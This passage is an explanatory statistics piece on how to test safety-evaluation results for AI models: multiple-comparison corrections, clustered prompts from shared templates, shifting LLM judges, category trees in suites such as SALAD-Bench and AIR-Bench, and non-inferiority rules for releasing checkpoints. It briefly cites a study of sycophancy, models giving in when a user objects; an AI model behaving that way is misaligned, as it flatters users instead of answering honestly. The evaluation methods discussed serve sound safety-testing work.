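| Items | Holm, yes/no marks | Holm, continuous scores | Romano–Wolf, yes/no marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.2% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 2.6% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
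| 1,000 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| All sizes | 2.3% | 3.1% | 3.5% |

Holm's procedure doesn't cause the 0.2%. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so the first threshold is 0.00026. Even with mid-p, at least 12 of the 15 items would have to change in the same direction to meet it. A suite with 15 prompts per family has the same problem because an exact test at the 0.0031 level requires ten of them to change.

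Romano–Wolf is a correction that uses resampled data to estimate how the tests vary together. Its family-wise error rate (FWER) was closer to the permitted 5% than that of Holm's procedure, but it was only slightly better at detecting differences. With yes/no marks, it separated the best model from all the others in 22.8% of simulations, compared with 21.9% for Holm's. On real benchmark data with only ten items, its FWER was 7.8%, and Arawjo recommends it only with at least 30 items.

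The two packages differ on bootstrap confidence intervals, which are computed by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed differences. evalci reports one with every paired test, while Arawjo strongly advises against them for fewer than 100 items. In the simulations with yes/no marks, which include some very lopsided cases, the standard 95% bootstrap interval contained the true difference 63% of the time with 15 items and 89% with 100. On real benchmark data, the figures were 83% and 95.5%.

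The number of comparisons still matters on large benchmarks. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The individual answers weren't public, so the analysis had to treat the models as if each had answered separate questions. Chandrahas argues that a paired analysis could only increase the number of significant gaps, but that may not be true if related questions tend to favour the same model.

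Pairing made little difference in a similar analysis of real answers. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models on 1,497 shared questions. Five of the 15 model pairs differed significantly before correction, whether or not the test paired answers by question, and three still did after Holm's correction. In a simulation of four equally good models, uncorrected paired tests had a family-wise error rate (FWER) of 19.2%. The Bonferroni correction reduced it to 4.2%, and a single test of whether any of the models differed had an error rate of 5.2%.

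### Prompts that share a template

Test authors often write one template and fill in different details. For example, one phishing template might produce ten prompts with different banks and names. If the intervention changes how the model responds to the template's wording, all ten answers may change together.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much more a small model's score on mathematics problems varies when many of the problems share a template. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws of problems. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and nominal 95% intervals that treated the 100 problems as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes, standard errors that accounted for such clustering were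 on average 1.4 to 2.1 times as large as those that ignored it.

These figures are for a single model's score, which depends on how hard the chosen templates are. In a before-and-after comparison, a template's difficulty cancels, but it still matters whether the *changes* cluster. The statistical model that Mandujano Reyes proposes doesn't cover this, because it gives each cluster of questions one effect that is the same for every language model, and that effect also cancels. An evaluator would need to add a term that lets the intervention's effect vary between clusters.

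The sign-flip test can handle clustered changes if the evaluator flips whole templates. *Multi-level block permutation* (2015) describes the general method, which rearranges blocks of related observations instead of single observations. Suppose one template's ten answers all become safe and nothing else in the family changes. Flipping prompts separately gives a p-value of 0.002, which would pass the strictest level in the tree, but flipping the whole template gives a p-value of 1 because only one unit changed. With whole-template flips, the minimum numbers in the earlier table apply to templates, so a family with ten templates can reach the 0.0031 level only if all ten shift in the same direction.

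Resampling clusters can fail badly when there are very few of them. When Qiu drew coding tasks from just two software projects, intervals from resampling whole projects contained the true score 53% of the time, and with one project they never did. Flipping whole clusters has no power when there are few of them, but it doesn't create the same false certainty. It still requires the clusters' changes to be independent and symmetric.

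Whether the shared templates matter depends on the null hypothesis. Under the fixed-prompt null, no prompt's chance of a safe answer changed, so prompts from the same template can't have shifted together. The evaluator can therefore flip each prompt separately if the model sampled the answers independently. Under the population null, the evaluator has to flip all the prompts from a template together, because another set of templates might have shifted the other way.

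Templates can also cut across the tree. Suppose the authors put 100 jailbreak wrappers, texts meant to talk a model out of refusing, around one request from each of the 16 families. Each wrapper then appears only once in a family, so the family tests are valid, but the families' z-scores rise and fall together. If their correlation is r, the pooled z-score of k families has a variance of

1 + (k − 1)r

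instead of 1. With a correlation of only 0.1, a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm about 9% of the time for a domain and 22% for the whole suite. The remedy is to flip all of a wrapper's answers together across every family below the node. This works with any root statistic, including the sum of squares.

Repeated answers to the same prompt also form a cluster. For the population null, ten answers to one prompt count as one prompt, so the evaluator averages them and flips the average. For the fixed-prompt null, repeated answers add evidence because the evaluator can shuffle the "before" and "after" labels among all the answers to a prompt. With five answers from each version, the labels can be arranged in 252 ways. If all five "before" answers were unsafe and all five "after" answers were safe, that prompt alone has a p-value of 2/252, or 0.008.

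### Errors by an automated judge

Evaluators often have another language model judge whether each answer is safe. A judge can make many mistakes without making the test invalid. Suppose it flags a share s of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones. If the intervention doesn't affect s or f, the measured change in the rate of unsafe answers is

(s − f) × the true change.

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a true drop of 10 points is measured as a drop of 8.5 points on average. The judge's errors reduce the test's power somewhat, but if the true change is zero, the expected measured change is also zero.

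Errors that a whole slice shares can also cancel, because a judge that mislabels ordinary security advice as hacking instructions will do so both before and after the intervention. But if the intervention changes the style of the answers in that family, the judge may start to score all of them differently. The tests of that family, its domain and the whole suite are then invalid as tests of safety, while tests of other branches are unaffected.

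If an intervention changes the judge's errors across the entire suite, the test at every node becomes invalid. For example, a fine-tune might add a polite warning to every answer without making any of them safer, and the judge might score the answers as safer because of the warning. The procedure then loses even weak control, because the root test is no longer valid. A rejection still shows that the answers changed in a way that affects the judge's scores, but it doesn't show that they became safer.

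Pooling results makes a shifting judge more likely to cause false alarms. If the judge wrongly marks an extra 2.4 answers per 100 as safe after the intervention, the expected z-score rises by about 0.5 for each family, 1 for a domain and 2 for the whole suite. At the 0.05 level, the false-alarm rate is then 8% for a family, 17% for a domain and 52% for the suite. Adding prompts increases all three rates. Correcting for a shifting judge takes new information. Clustering can also affect every node, but the evaluator can correct for it by regrouping the same results.

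Changing the judge can change whether a result is statistically significant. *Autorubric* (2026) compares research reports by two AI systems on 65 questions. A paired permutation test gave a p-value of 0.003 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 0.219 with Gemini 3 Flash.

Even judges that almost always agree can differ on whether a result is significant. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent models 190 harmful requests in two versions, translating either the instruction or the harmful content into another language. With Spanish, the first judge found that DeepSeek refused only one of the two versions for 14 requests, 12 in one direction and 2 in the other. The exact p-value was 0.013, or 0.065 after Holm's correction for six tests. A second judge found the same 5.3-point difference, but the exact p-value was 0.006, or 0.025 after correction.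 A split of 11 to 1 would give that difference and p-value, so two or three labels may have decided whether the result was significant.

The two judges agreed on about 98% of refusals. In a check of 185 answers, one judge matched the human reference on 182 refusal marks and the other on 183. They matched it less often on whether the answer gave useful harmful content, with 178 and 177 matching marks.

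High agreement with people doesn't show that a judge is safe to use in a test. In Arawjo's simulations with graded scores, false alarms were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually call almost perfect. For yes/no marks, higher agreement reduced the risk. But with a strongly biased judge, about 37% of tests still gave false alarms when agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for chance.

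Gao and colleagues and Arawjo both correct the judge with *prediction-powered inference*, which combines many judge marks with a few human ones. In its simplest form, the estimated change is

average judge difference on the unlabelled prompts + average of (human difference − judge difference) on the labelled prompts.

If the judge measures a 12-point improvement on the unlabelled prompts but overstates the change by 5 points on the labelled ones, the corrected estimate is 7 points. The prompts to label must be chosen at random, and people must label both answers to each one.

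In Arawjo's simulations of biased judges, an ordinary paired t-test on the judge's marks raised false alarms 15.4% of the time, compared with 5.3% for the corrected version. With marks from real judges, the rates were 79% and 5.3%. The 79% comes from a deliberately harsh test in which a different judge marked each side of the comparison. Gao and colleagues also give a sign-flip version of the correction, which requires the human and judge differences to be jointly symmetric.

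The correction costs a lot of power. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-labelled prompts and a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between human and judge marks. If people label 30 of the 100 prompts in a family and the differences have that correlation, the family is worth about

30 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 42

fully labelled prompts. Doing this for all 16 families means labelling 960 answers. Even if the human marks confirmed the differences in the running example, every z-score would shrink by about a third. The suite's would drop from 2.275 to 1.47 and the fraud domain's from 4.55 to 2.94. The descent would stop at the root, but an evaluator who had planned to start with the four domains at 0.0125 each could still report fraud.

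## Can a safety suite's categories serve as the tree?

Many published safety suites already sort their prompts into layers of risk categories, which an evaluator could use as a tree. *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) sorts about 21,000 harmful questions into six domains, 16 tasks and 66 categories, with at least 200 questions in each category. Its malicious use domain, for example, covers security threats, fraud and defamation. With the suite itself as the root, the tree has 89 nodes.

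Under Meinshausen's levels, each category is tested at 0.05/66 = 0.00076. For yes/no marks, the exact test sets a minimum number of changed answers at each level:

| Node | Prompts | Level | Changed answers needed, all in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole suite | about 21,000 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Domain with 11 categories | at least 2,200 | 0.0083 | 8 |
| Task with four categories | at least 800 | 0.0030 | 10 |
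| Category | at least 200 | 0.00076 | 12 |

Twelve answers are 6% of a category with 200 prompts, so a moderate effect could be large enough to detect. If one answer moves the other way, the evaluator needs 16 changed answers. In tasks with two to four categories, the higher significance level for leaves that Ehm and colleagues proved valid reduces the requirement from 12 changed answers to 11.

Improvements are harder to find in a model that is already fairly safe. Li and colleagues noted that models of the time gave safe answers to about 99% of the plain questions in earlier benchmarks. At that rate, a category of 200 prompts has two unsafe answers and a task with four categories has eight, so neither can reach its minimum even if the intervention fixes them all. A domain with 11 categories has 22 unsafe answers, which is enough. The evaluator could still detect harm in a single category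 if its safety rate fell from 99% to 93%.

AIR-Bench 2024, which takes its categories from government regulations and company policies, has 314 categories at its lowest level, with about 18 prompts in each. The significance level for one category is 0.05/314 = 0.00016, so 14 of the 18 answers would have to change in the same direction. If one answer changed the other way, the other 17 would all have to change. A model that already answered five of the 18 safely could never show a significant improvement, because only 13 answers are left to improve. But seven such categories under one parent would have about 126 prompts, and only 11 answers would have to change in the same direction. In a suite like this, the tree is useful mainly for testing groups of categories.

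A category's name may also not fit every prompt in it. Li and colleagues had three language models label questions from public datasets and required unanimous agreement. In a random sample, these labels matched human labels 94.3% of the time. At that rate, about 11 of the 200 prompts in a category belong somewhere else. The test is still valid for the 200 prompts as a set, but if the intervention had a large effect on a neighbouring category, misplaced prompts from that category could account for most of the 12 changed answers.

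Combining datasets can introduce larger mistakes. Zhou and colleagues inherited a mapping that puts copyright requests under physical harm. The requests come from HarmBench, an older set of harmful prompts. An evaluator who rejected the node null for physical harm in such a suite might have found a change in how the model handles requests for song lyrics.

### Categories that cross

A tree requires each slice to have one parent, but the features evaluators care about often cross. A suite may use the same attack styles in every domain, or test the same capability in several languages. Someone then has to decide which feature the tree splits on first.

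The decision can change the result. Suppose the four families in each domain of the running example are the same four styles of request, with the z-scores in the same order as before:

| | Plain request | Role play | Fiction | Translation | Pooled z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 4.55 |
| Cyber | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.15 |
| Self-harm | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −1.15 |
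| Privacy | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −1.00 |
| Pooled z-score | 2.35 | 1.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 2.275 |

With domains first, the evaluator rejects the suite and then fraud. With styles first, the evaluator also rejects the suite, but rejecting a style at the 0.0125 level takes a pooled z-score of about 2.50. The highest is 2.35, so the search ends without locating the change. Matching the styles to the z-scores differently wouldn't help, because 2.35 already pools the highest z-score from each domain.

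All four styles did change, since each contains a fraud slice, but each also contains three unchanged slices that dilute the evidence. The reverse happens with a filter that catches role play in every domain. If the four role-play slices had z-scores of 2.5, 2.4, 2.2 and 2.0 and all other slices had 0, the pooled z-score would be 4.55 for role play and at most 1.25 for any domain. So it makes sense to split by domain first for a fine-tune on fraud data and by style first for a jailbreak filter.

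An evaluator who doesn't know what to expect can use both trees. They test the suite once at 0.05 and then test the four domains and four styles at 0.00625 each, so that the eight levels add up to 0.05. Fraud still passes easily, but each slice is tested at a stricter level on each route, 0.0016 instead of 0.0031. Running both trees at the full levels and reporting the better one could nearly double the error rate.

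Two features can also vary together within a single slice. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal et al., 2026) examines SycEval, a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give in when a user disagrees. SycEval compares objections made before the model answers with objections made afterwards, but in its two mildest versions, only the early objection names a specific answer. When Gupta and colleagues made both objections name an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five model conditions. A tree that split the prompts by timing would have mislabeled the difference between its branches as an effect of timing.

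### Slices with more than one parent

Some prompts belong to two categories. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), which describes the taxonomy behind AIR-Bench, lists "Unauthorized Privacy Violations" and "Types of Sensitive Data" as separate categories on the same level. A request to publish someone's health records fits both. An evaluator can put the prompts tagged with both into a separate slice and make it a child of both categories. The tree then becomes a directed acyclic graph, and Ramdas and colleagues control the FDR on graphs of this kind.

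*A multiple testing method for hypotheses structured in a Directed Acyclic Graph* (Meijer and Goeman, 2015) gives a top-down method for such graphs that strongly controls the FWER. Meinshausen's levels don't work here because they count shared slices more than once. In the grid of domains and styles, each group of four slices would have a level of 0.0125. If only one slice changed, three domains and three styles would be exposed nulls, and their levels alone would add up to 0.075.

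Meijer and Goeman instead let each slice pass its share of the level up through the graph:

1. Give each slice that the evaluator has not rejected a weight of 1.
2. Starting from the slices, pass each node's weight up to its parents in equal parts, as long as there are parents that the evaluator has not rejected.
3. Test each node at α times the weight that ends up there, divided by the total weight of all unrejected slices.
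4. After any rejection, repeat the calculation. Stop when there are no new rejections.

The method has two versions, which differ when the evaluator has rejected only some of a node's parents. In the *all-parents* version, the node passes its whole weight to the remaining parents, and the evaluator must reject those too before testing the node. In the *any-parent* version, the node keeps the share that would have gone to the rejected parents, so the evaluator can test it straight away.

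At the start, all the weight in the grid flows to the suite, which the evaluator tests at 0.05. The levels then develop as follows:

| Node | After rejecting the suite | After also rejecting fraud, all-parents | After also rejecting fraud, any-parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.00625 | – | – |
| Each other domain | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
| Each style | 0.00625 | 0.0078 | 0.00625 |
| Each fraud slice | 0 | 0 | 0.0016 |

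Neither version finds anything beyond fraud. The smallest p-value among the styles is 0.019, and the smallest among the fraud slices is 0.0124. But the evaluator found fraud without having to put domains above styles in the tree, and the same procedure would have found a change concentrated in role play.

If the any-parent version rejects a slice, the evaluator can also reject all the slice's other parents without testing them, because a change in a slice is a change in every group that contains it. These extra rejections can be false only if the rejection of the slice was false.

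The proof uses Goeman and Solari's sequential rejection principle. Passing weight upwards keeps the total weight the same, so the levels always add up to α. More rejections can't lower the level of a remaining node, because fewer other nodes can receive its children's weight and the total in step 3 can only shrink. The method therefore needs only valid p-values, which can depend on each other in any way.

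Meijer and Goeman's method can raise the levels further when every group consists entirely of slices in the graph. A rejected group must then contain at least one changed slice. After rejecting the suite, for example, at most 15 of the 16 slices can be unchanged, so the levels for domains and styles rise from 0.00625 to 0.0067. Finding the best possible levels is computationally hard in large graphs, but faster approximations keep the guarantee.

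The method is available in the R package cherry. In *Using the cherry R package*, Goeman, Solari and Meijer (2021) demonstrate it on simulated data with four variables, of which the second and third have real effects. They test eight overlapping sets of variables, and the all-parents version rejects exactly the six that contain a variable with an effect.

### Fixing the tree before seeing the results

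All these guarantees assume that the evaluator chose the groups without looking at the results. Suppose a suite has 16 independent unchanged slices and one slice that changed so much that the root test is sure to reject. If the evaluator groups the four unchanged slices with the highest z-scores, the group's pooled z-score will average about 2.4 instead of 0. A test of that group at the 0.05 level would usually give a false positive.

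Selecting individual prompts by their results can cause a similar problem. To build a harder subset of SALAD-Bench, Li and colleagues applied attacks to about 4,000 questions, producing some 240,000 prompts, and kept the 5,000 that drew the highest share of unsafe answers from a set of models. An evaluator who used those recorded answers as the "before" results would be comparing unusually bad answers with ordinary ones. As an extreme example, suppose a model answers each of 24 prompts unsafely half the time, and the prompts are in the suite only because its recorded answers were unsafe. If the same model answered them again, about 12 answers would change from unsafe to safe and none from safe to unsafe, which is enough to report an improvement in a category. The evaluator can avoid this by collecting new answers from both versions of the model.

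Automated searches for slices where a model fails choose the groups by their results on purpose. *Measurement Under Selection* tests a way of checking such findings, called JANUS. The auditor first fixes a list of yes/no properties of the prompts, such as whether a question is long, and divides the prompts into a discovery set and a holdout set. JANUS then works in three steps:

1. On the discovery set, measure how much the model's error rate differs between prompts with and without each property.
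2. Shuffle the yes/no labels across the prompts to create *decoys*, fake properties that have nothing to do with the errors. Choose a threshold at which the decoys suggest that at most 10% of the selected properties are there by chance.
3. Report a selected property only if the holdout set shows a difference in the same direction of at least ten percentage points.

In a test where the weakness was known, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to look up codes in linked tables. It made errors on 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six properties, five of which involved long chains. It confirmed none of the seven properties tested on one public benchmark and none of the 41 tested on another.

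The decoys offered no advantage over standard methods. With the false discovery rate set at 10%, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with permutation p-values selected the same properties as JANUS on all three datasets. It also made fewer false selections when the errors were shuffled to remove any real pattern. With 41 properties, JANUS selected at least one in 23% of these simulations, and Benjamini-Hochberg did so in 4.6%. The holdout check reduced these figures to 8.5% and 1.4%. JANUS has no proven limit on false discoveries, although using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 cut its false reports by more than half.

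Fresh data therefore helped both methods, but dividing a small dataset leaves little statistical power. With 115 to 160 prompts in total, when the real difference was ten percentage points, JANUS confirmed it less than 4% of the time. It needed differences of about 36 to 47 points to reach 80% power.

Splitting the prompts is less of a problem when the evaluator only needs to confirm a change in a whole domain. If the evaluator in the running example searched with half of each family's prompts and found the same proportions of changed answers in the other half, every z-score would shrink by a factor of √2. The strongest fraud family's z-score would drop from 2.5 to 1.77, which is not significant even as a single test. The fraud domain's z-score would drop from 4.55 to 3.22, with a p-value of 0.0013.

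### Which tests belong together?

Before correcting for multiple tests, the evaluator has to decide which tests to count. Gupta and colleagues show how much can depend on this decision. They moved an instruction about the answer format from the user's objection to the original question. On 36 shared questions, this made Qwen2.5-3B give in 19.0 percentage points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. The p-value for the difference between the two models was 0.0059. They then applied Holm's procedure to three different families of tests:

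| Tests counted together | Number | Rank of this p-value | Holm threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main hypotheses only | 6 | 4 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| All tests on the position of the instruction | 13 | 2 | 0.0042 | No |
| All the listed comparisons | 41 | 18 | 0.0021 | No |

Gupta and colleagues adopted the family of six. They argue that using the largest family penalises a hypothesis for being replicated and gives control tests the same weight as main claims. Their argument is reasonable, and they report all three results. But an evaluator who chooses among families after seeing the p-values can nearly always find one in which a borderline result passes, so the 5% limit holds only if the family is fixed beforehand.

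An evaluator who uses a tree must still choose whether to test everything together or separately. If they run SALAD-Bench on three models with two scoring rules, a single tree has 396 leaves, and a category needs at least 14 changed answers instead of 12. With six separate trees at 0.05 each, the minimum stays at 12, but the probability of a false claim somewhere could be as high as 30%. One tree is right if the evaluator plans to report whichever model or scoring rule shows a change. Separate trees make sense if different people will make a separate decision about each model.

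### What has been tried on language models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to run a top-down test with FWER control on a safety suite. Existing work mostly uses flat corrections. For example, *Fisher Random Walk* (2025) tests whether one model is better than another in each of several domains. It controls the FWER by comparing every result with a threshold for the largest one, and does not use any nesting among the domains.

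*Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) uses Holm's procedure to compare a content moderation system's errors across three language groups. None of the six comparisons was significant even before correction, so no other correction method could have helped. The widest gap in false alarms, 8 percentage points, was measured on only 12 harmless items in one group and 46 in the other, which gave the test about 11% power to detect it.

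In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) use a tree with topics divided by difficulty. They aim to limit a model's error rate in every group by having the model decline questions when it is too uncertain. They apply a Bonferroni correction across all the nodes and leave out any with fewer than 30 examples. On a set of science questions, the finer groups mattered more than the correction. Without the division by difficulty, about 11% of trials broke the error limit, compared with none for the full tree on the two stronger models. The method certifies one version of a model and does not test whether an intervention changed it.

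Bias audits can also involve many groups. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) asked three models for advice in nine domains, changing only the user's name, to see whether names associated with high or low social status got different answers. They controlled the FDR within each comparison of word use, but not across domains, models and measures, so they call the patterns across domains descriptive. They recommend choosing the measures in advance, since reporting only the significant ones leads to false positives.

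Their results include a real case of effects that could cancel at the root. Most overall effects were small and not significant. The clearest were in employment advice, where GPT-4o mini was more positive towards users with high-status names (d = 0.48) and Qwen-2.5 was more positive towards those with low-status names (d = −0.37). Pooling z-scores across the models in one tree would largely hide both effects.

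## Does a branch that was not rejected count as safe?

Failing to reject a branch does not show that it is safe. The evidence at the top of the branch fell short of a threshold, so the descent skipped everything below it. In the 16-slice suite, the evaluator with the corrected tree never tested the 12 families in cyber, self-harm and privacy. They tested the four fraud families and rejected none, although the fine-tune had changed all four. In 14 of the 25 education trials that Bowers and colleagues analysed, the descent ended at the root without testing any college or block.

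Harm in a single slice can easily go unnoticed because the unchanged slices around it dilute the evidence. Suppose the fine-tune made one self-harm family 10 points less safe and changed nothing else. If the standard error is 4.75 points, as in the strongest fraud family, the expected z-score is −2.1 for that family but only −0.53 for the whole suite. The root test would reject about 8% of the time, and otherwise the evaluator would stop without testing any family.

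### Releasing a model because no test found harm

All the error rates so far limit false alarms, not missed changes. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) explains that when a developer updates part of a system, a false alarm only adds testing, while a missed fault puts a broken system into use.

If a developer releases every model in which no test finds harm, correcting for multiple tests makes release easier, because each test then needs stronger evidence to find harm. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated updates in which one slice lost 2.2 points and the others gained 8, with 512 examples in each slice. The largest loss allowed in any slice was 2 points, so the developer should have rejected every update.

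| Release rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release unless a corrected test finds harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Release only if every slice passes a non-inferiority test | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The harm here was only 0.2 points over the limit, so it was nearly impossible to detect. But the first rule also lets through large harms when data are scarce. Zhang and colleagues calculate that with a limit of 5 points and a standard error of 10, if a slice loses 20 points, a developer using this rule releases the model 56% of the time. With a non-inferiority test, the developer releases it less than 0.1% of the time.

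### Testing that no slice got much worse

A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the slice got worse by at least some margin ε, so rejecting it supports the claim that any loss is smaller than ε. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends fixing the margin in advance, at a size below which a loss would not matter in practice. With enough prompts for a normal approximation, the evaluator computes

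z = (average change + ε) / standard error

and rejects at the 5% level if z is at least 1.645.

With a margin of 5 points, the strongest fraud family passes easily, since (12 + 5)/4.75 = 3.6. The self-harm family with a z-score of −1.2 fails. If its standard error is also 4.75, its measured change is −5.7 points, which is beyond the margin.

To claim that *no* slice got worse by ε or more, the evaluator tests each slice at the full 5% level against the null hypothesis that it did, and makes the claim only if every test rejects. This needs no correction for the number of slices. If the claim is false, at least one slice got worse by ε or more, so its null hypothesis is true. The evaluator can make the claim only by rejecting that hypothesis, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other tests to reject as well cannot raise that probability, so the 5% limit holds however the tests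 depend on each other.

The evaluator needs the correction again to list the slices that passed when others failed. With equal standard errors and a 5-point margin, seven of the 16 families pass at the 5% level, including all four in fraud and three in cyber. After Holm's correction, the evaluator can list only five, the four fraud families and one cyber family.

Pooling families into domains doesn't help, because a non-inferiority test of a domain's average limits only the average. If one of a domain's four families lost 16 points and the other three stayed the same, the average would fall by only 4.

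### The price of testing every slice

The evaluator avoids a correction but loses power, because every slice has to pass. If the slices are independent and each has a 90% chance of passing, all 16 pass with probability

0.9^16 ≈ 0.19.

The FDA, the US drug regulator, gives the same calculation in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) for drugs that must succeed on two outcomes. If the power is 80% for each outcome, it is 64% for both. The FDA does not accept testing each outcome at a significance level of 0.06 or 0.07 to compensate for the lost power.

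In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, updates that improved every slice by 1 point passed 96% of the time with one slice, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. When the 32 slices shared the same random variation, 96% of updates passed, because the slices then tended to pass or fail together. Increasing the data to 2,048 examples per slice also let nearly every update pass.

For a slice that didn't change, the number of prompts needed is about

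n = (1.645 + b)² × c / ε²,

where c is the share of answers whose mark changes in either direction and b depends on the power (0.84 for 80%, 1.28 for 90%). In the strongest fraud family, c was 24%. At a similar rate, a family needs about 820 prompts for a 90% chance of passing with a 5-point margin. For a 90% chance that all 16 families pass, each needs about 1,630. If only 5% of answers change, about 340 are enough.

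Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses this formula to plan comparisons between language models and their compressed versions. With a 2-point margin, MMLU requires 2,164 questions and the harder GPQA 749, because compression changes fewer of the marks on GPQA. These sample sizes give 80% power for a non-inferiority test, which only has to rule out a 2-point loss. Singh reports the same power for an equivalence test, which must also rule out a 2-point gain, but that test has only about 60% power if the models are equally good. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none stated a margin in advance.

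A guarantee that doesn't rely on the normal approximation can require far more data. Zhang and colleagues tested small networks that recognise handwritten digits, using a bound that holds for any scores within a known range. Each digit had about 36 test images, and the margin was 3 points. All ten attempts failed, including five where further training had raised average accuracy. Even with no measured change, the bound would require about 6,700 images per digit. Their procedure keeps the old model whenever a test fails, so a lack of data delays an upgrade but can't lead to a harmful release.

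### No failures in 100 prompts

A model with a perfect score can still give unsafe answers. If it answers a share p of requests unsafely, it passes 100 independent prompts with probability (1 − p)^100. This is 5% when p is 2.95%, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3%. For n independent prompts, the limit is about 3/n. If the 100 prompts come from ten templates whose variants always pass or fail together, there are only ten independent results and the limit is 26%.

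*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this calculation to public safety suites. If a model has no failures in 520 prompts, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, and with none in 2,100 the limit is 0.14%. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would still pass all 313 StrongREJECT prompts 73% of the time.

If all 16 families have perfect scores, the evaluator can claim that none has a failure rate above 3%, again without a correction. Pooling the 1,600 prompts gives a limit of 0.19%, but this applies only to the average failure rate across families.

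These limits apply to requests like the ones in the suite. An auditor who searches for weak spots instead of sampling at random can't use them. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows that passing such an audit certifies a model in general only if the auditor's search would eventually find any sizeable group of prompts on which the model performs badly. Otherwise, passing shows only that this search failed to find such a group.

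### Which way did it change, and by how much?

Rejecting a node's null hypothesis means that something changed, but the change may be an improvement. The fraud domain's pooled z-score of 4.55 is evidence that at least one fraud family became safer, but another could have become less safe.

An evaluator looking for harm can run the descent with one-sided tests, where each node's null hypothesis is that no slice below it became less safe. The sum of squared z-scores is unsuitable because improvements raise it too. Pooled z-scores are valid, but improvements in some slices can cancel out harm in others. Fisher's test on one-sided p-values largely avoids this problem, because a slice that clearly improved has a p-value near 1 and adds almost nothing to the test statistic.

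For example, if self-harm were the mirror image of fraud, the suite's pooled z-score would be positive (0.575), but Fisher's sum for harm would be 47.6, just above the 5% cut-off of 46.2 for 16 independent slices. In the self-harm domain, the sum would be 35.9, far above the 0.0125-level cut-off of 19.5. The evaluator must choose the direction before seeing the results or give each direction half of α.

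The size of a change matters as much as its direction, so the evaluator should report an interval for every located slice or domain. Ordinary 95% intervals are too narrow for results picked out because they were large. Computing 98.75% intervals for all four domains avoids this problem, because by Boole's inequality all four are correct at least 95% of the time. With a standard error of 4.75 points for every family, they are:

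| Domain | Average change in safe answers | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | +10.8 points | +4.9 to +16.7 |
| Cyber | +5.1 points | −0.8 to +11.0 |
| Self-harm | −2.7 points | −8.7 to +3.2 |
| Privacy | −2.4 points | −8.3 to +3.6 |

The intervals also describe the branches the evaluator didn't reject. The average safety score for self-harm may have fallen by more than 8 points, and reporting only "no significant change" would leave out that possibility.

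Xu and Wu used intervals to separate questions that had barely changed from those with too little evidence. They called a question "practically equivalent" only if the whole 95% interval for its change lay within 20 points of zero. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 57% of the instruction-following questions met this standard and 23% were inconclusive, even with 50 answers per question from each model. A measured decline can also have a narrow cause. The newer model's 3.9-point drop shrank to 0.04 points when the marking ignored small differences in format.

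### Testing one checkpoint after another

Developers often run the same suite on many *checkpoints*, saved versions of a model in training. If 20 checkpoints are all unchanged and the tests are independent, testing each at 0.05 gives at least one false alarm with probability

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

The simplest remedy is to divide α among the checkpoints in advance. With 20 equal shares, each checkpoint's root has a level of 0.0025, which requires a z-score of 3.02, so the running example's 2.275 would no longer pass. If the evaluator had planned to start with the four domains at 0.000625 each, they could still report fraud. But testing at stricter levels also misses more harm. If a false alarm only leads to a rerun on fresh prompts, accepting one false alarm in every 20 checkpoints may be better than applying the correction.

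The danger in release decisions is that a bad checkpoint passes by luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, all slightly beyond the tolerance. At least one passed an uncorrected non-inferiority test in 97.5% of simulations, compared with 3.0% when they divided α by 100. Instead of dividing α, a developer can fix the order of the candidates in advance, test each at the full α and stop at the first failure.

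Dividing α doesn't make it safe to keep adjusting a model to the same prompts. If a developer trains the next checkpoint on the prompts that the last one failed, the new checkpoint's score on them no longer shows how it would handle new requests. Small losses can also add up when each checkpoint is compared only with the previous one. With a 5-point margin, ten updates could make a family almost 50 points less safe even though each stays within the margin. Comparing every checkpoint with the same original model prevents this.

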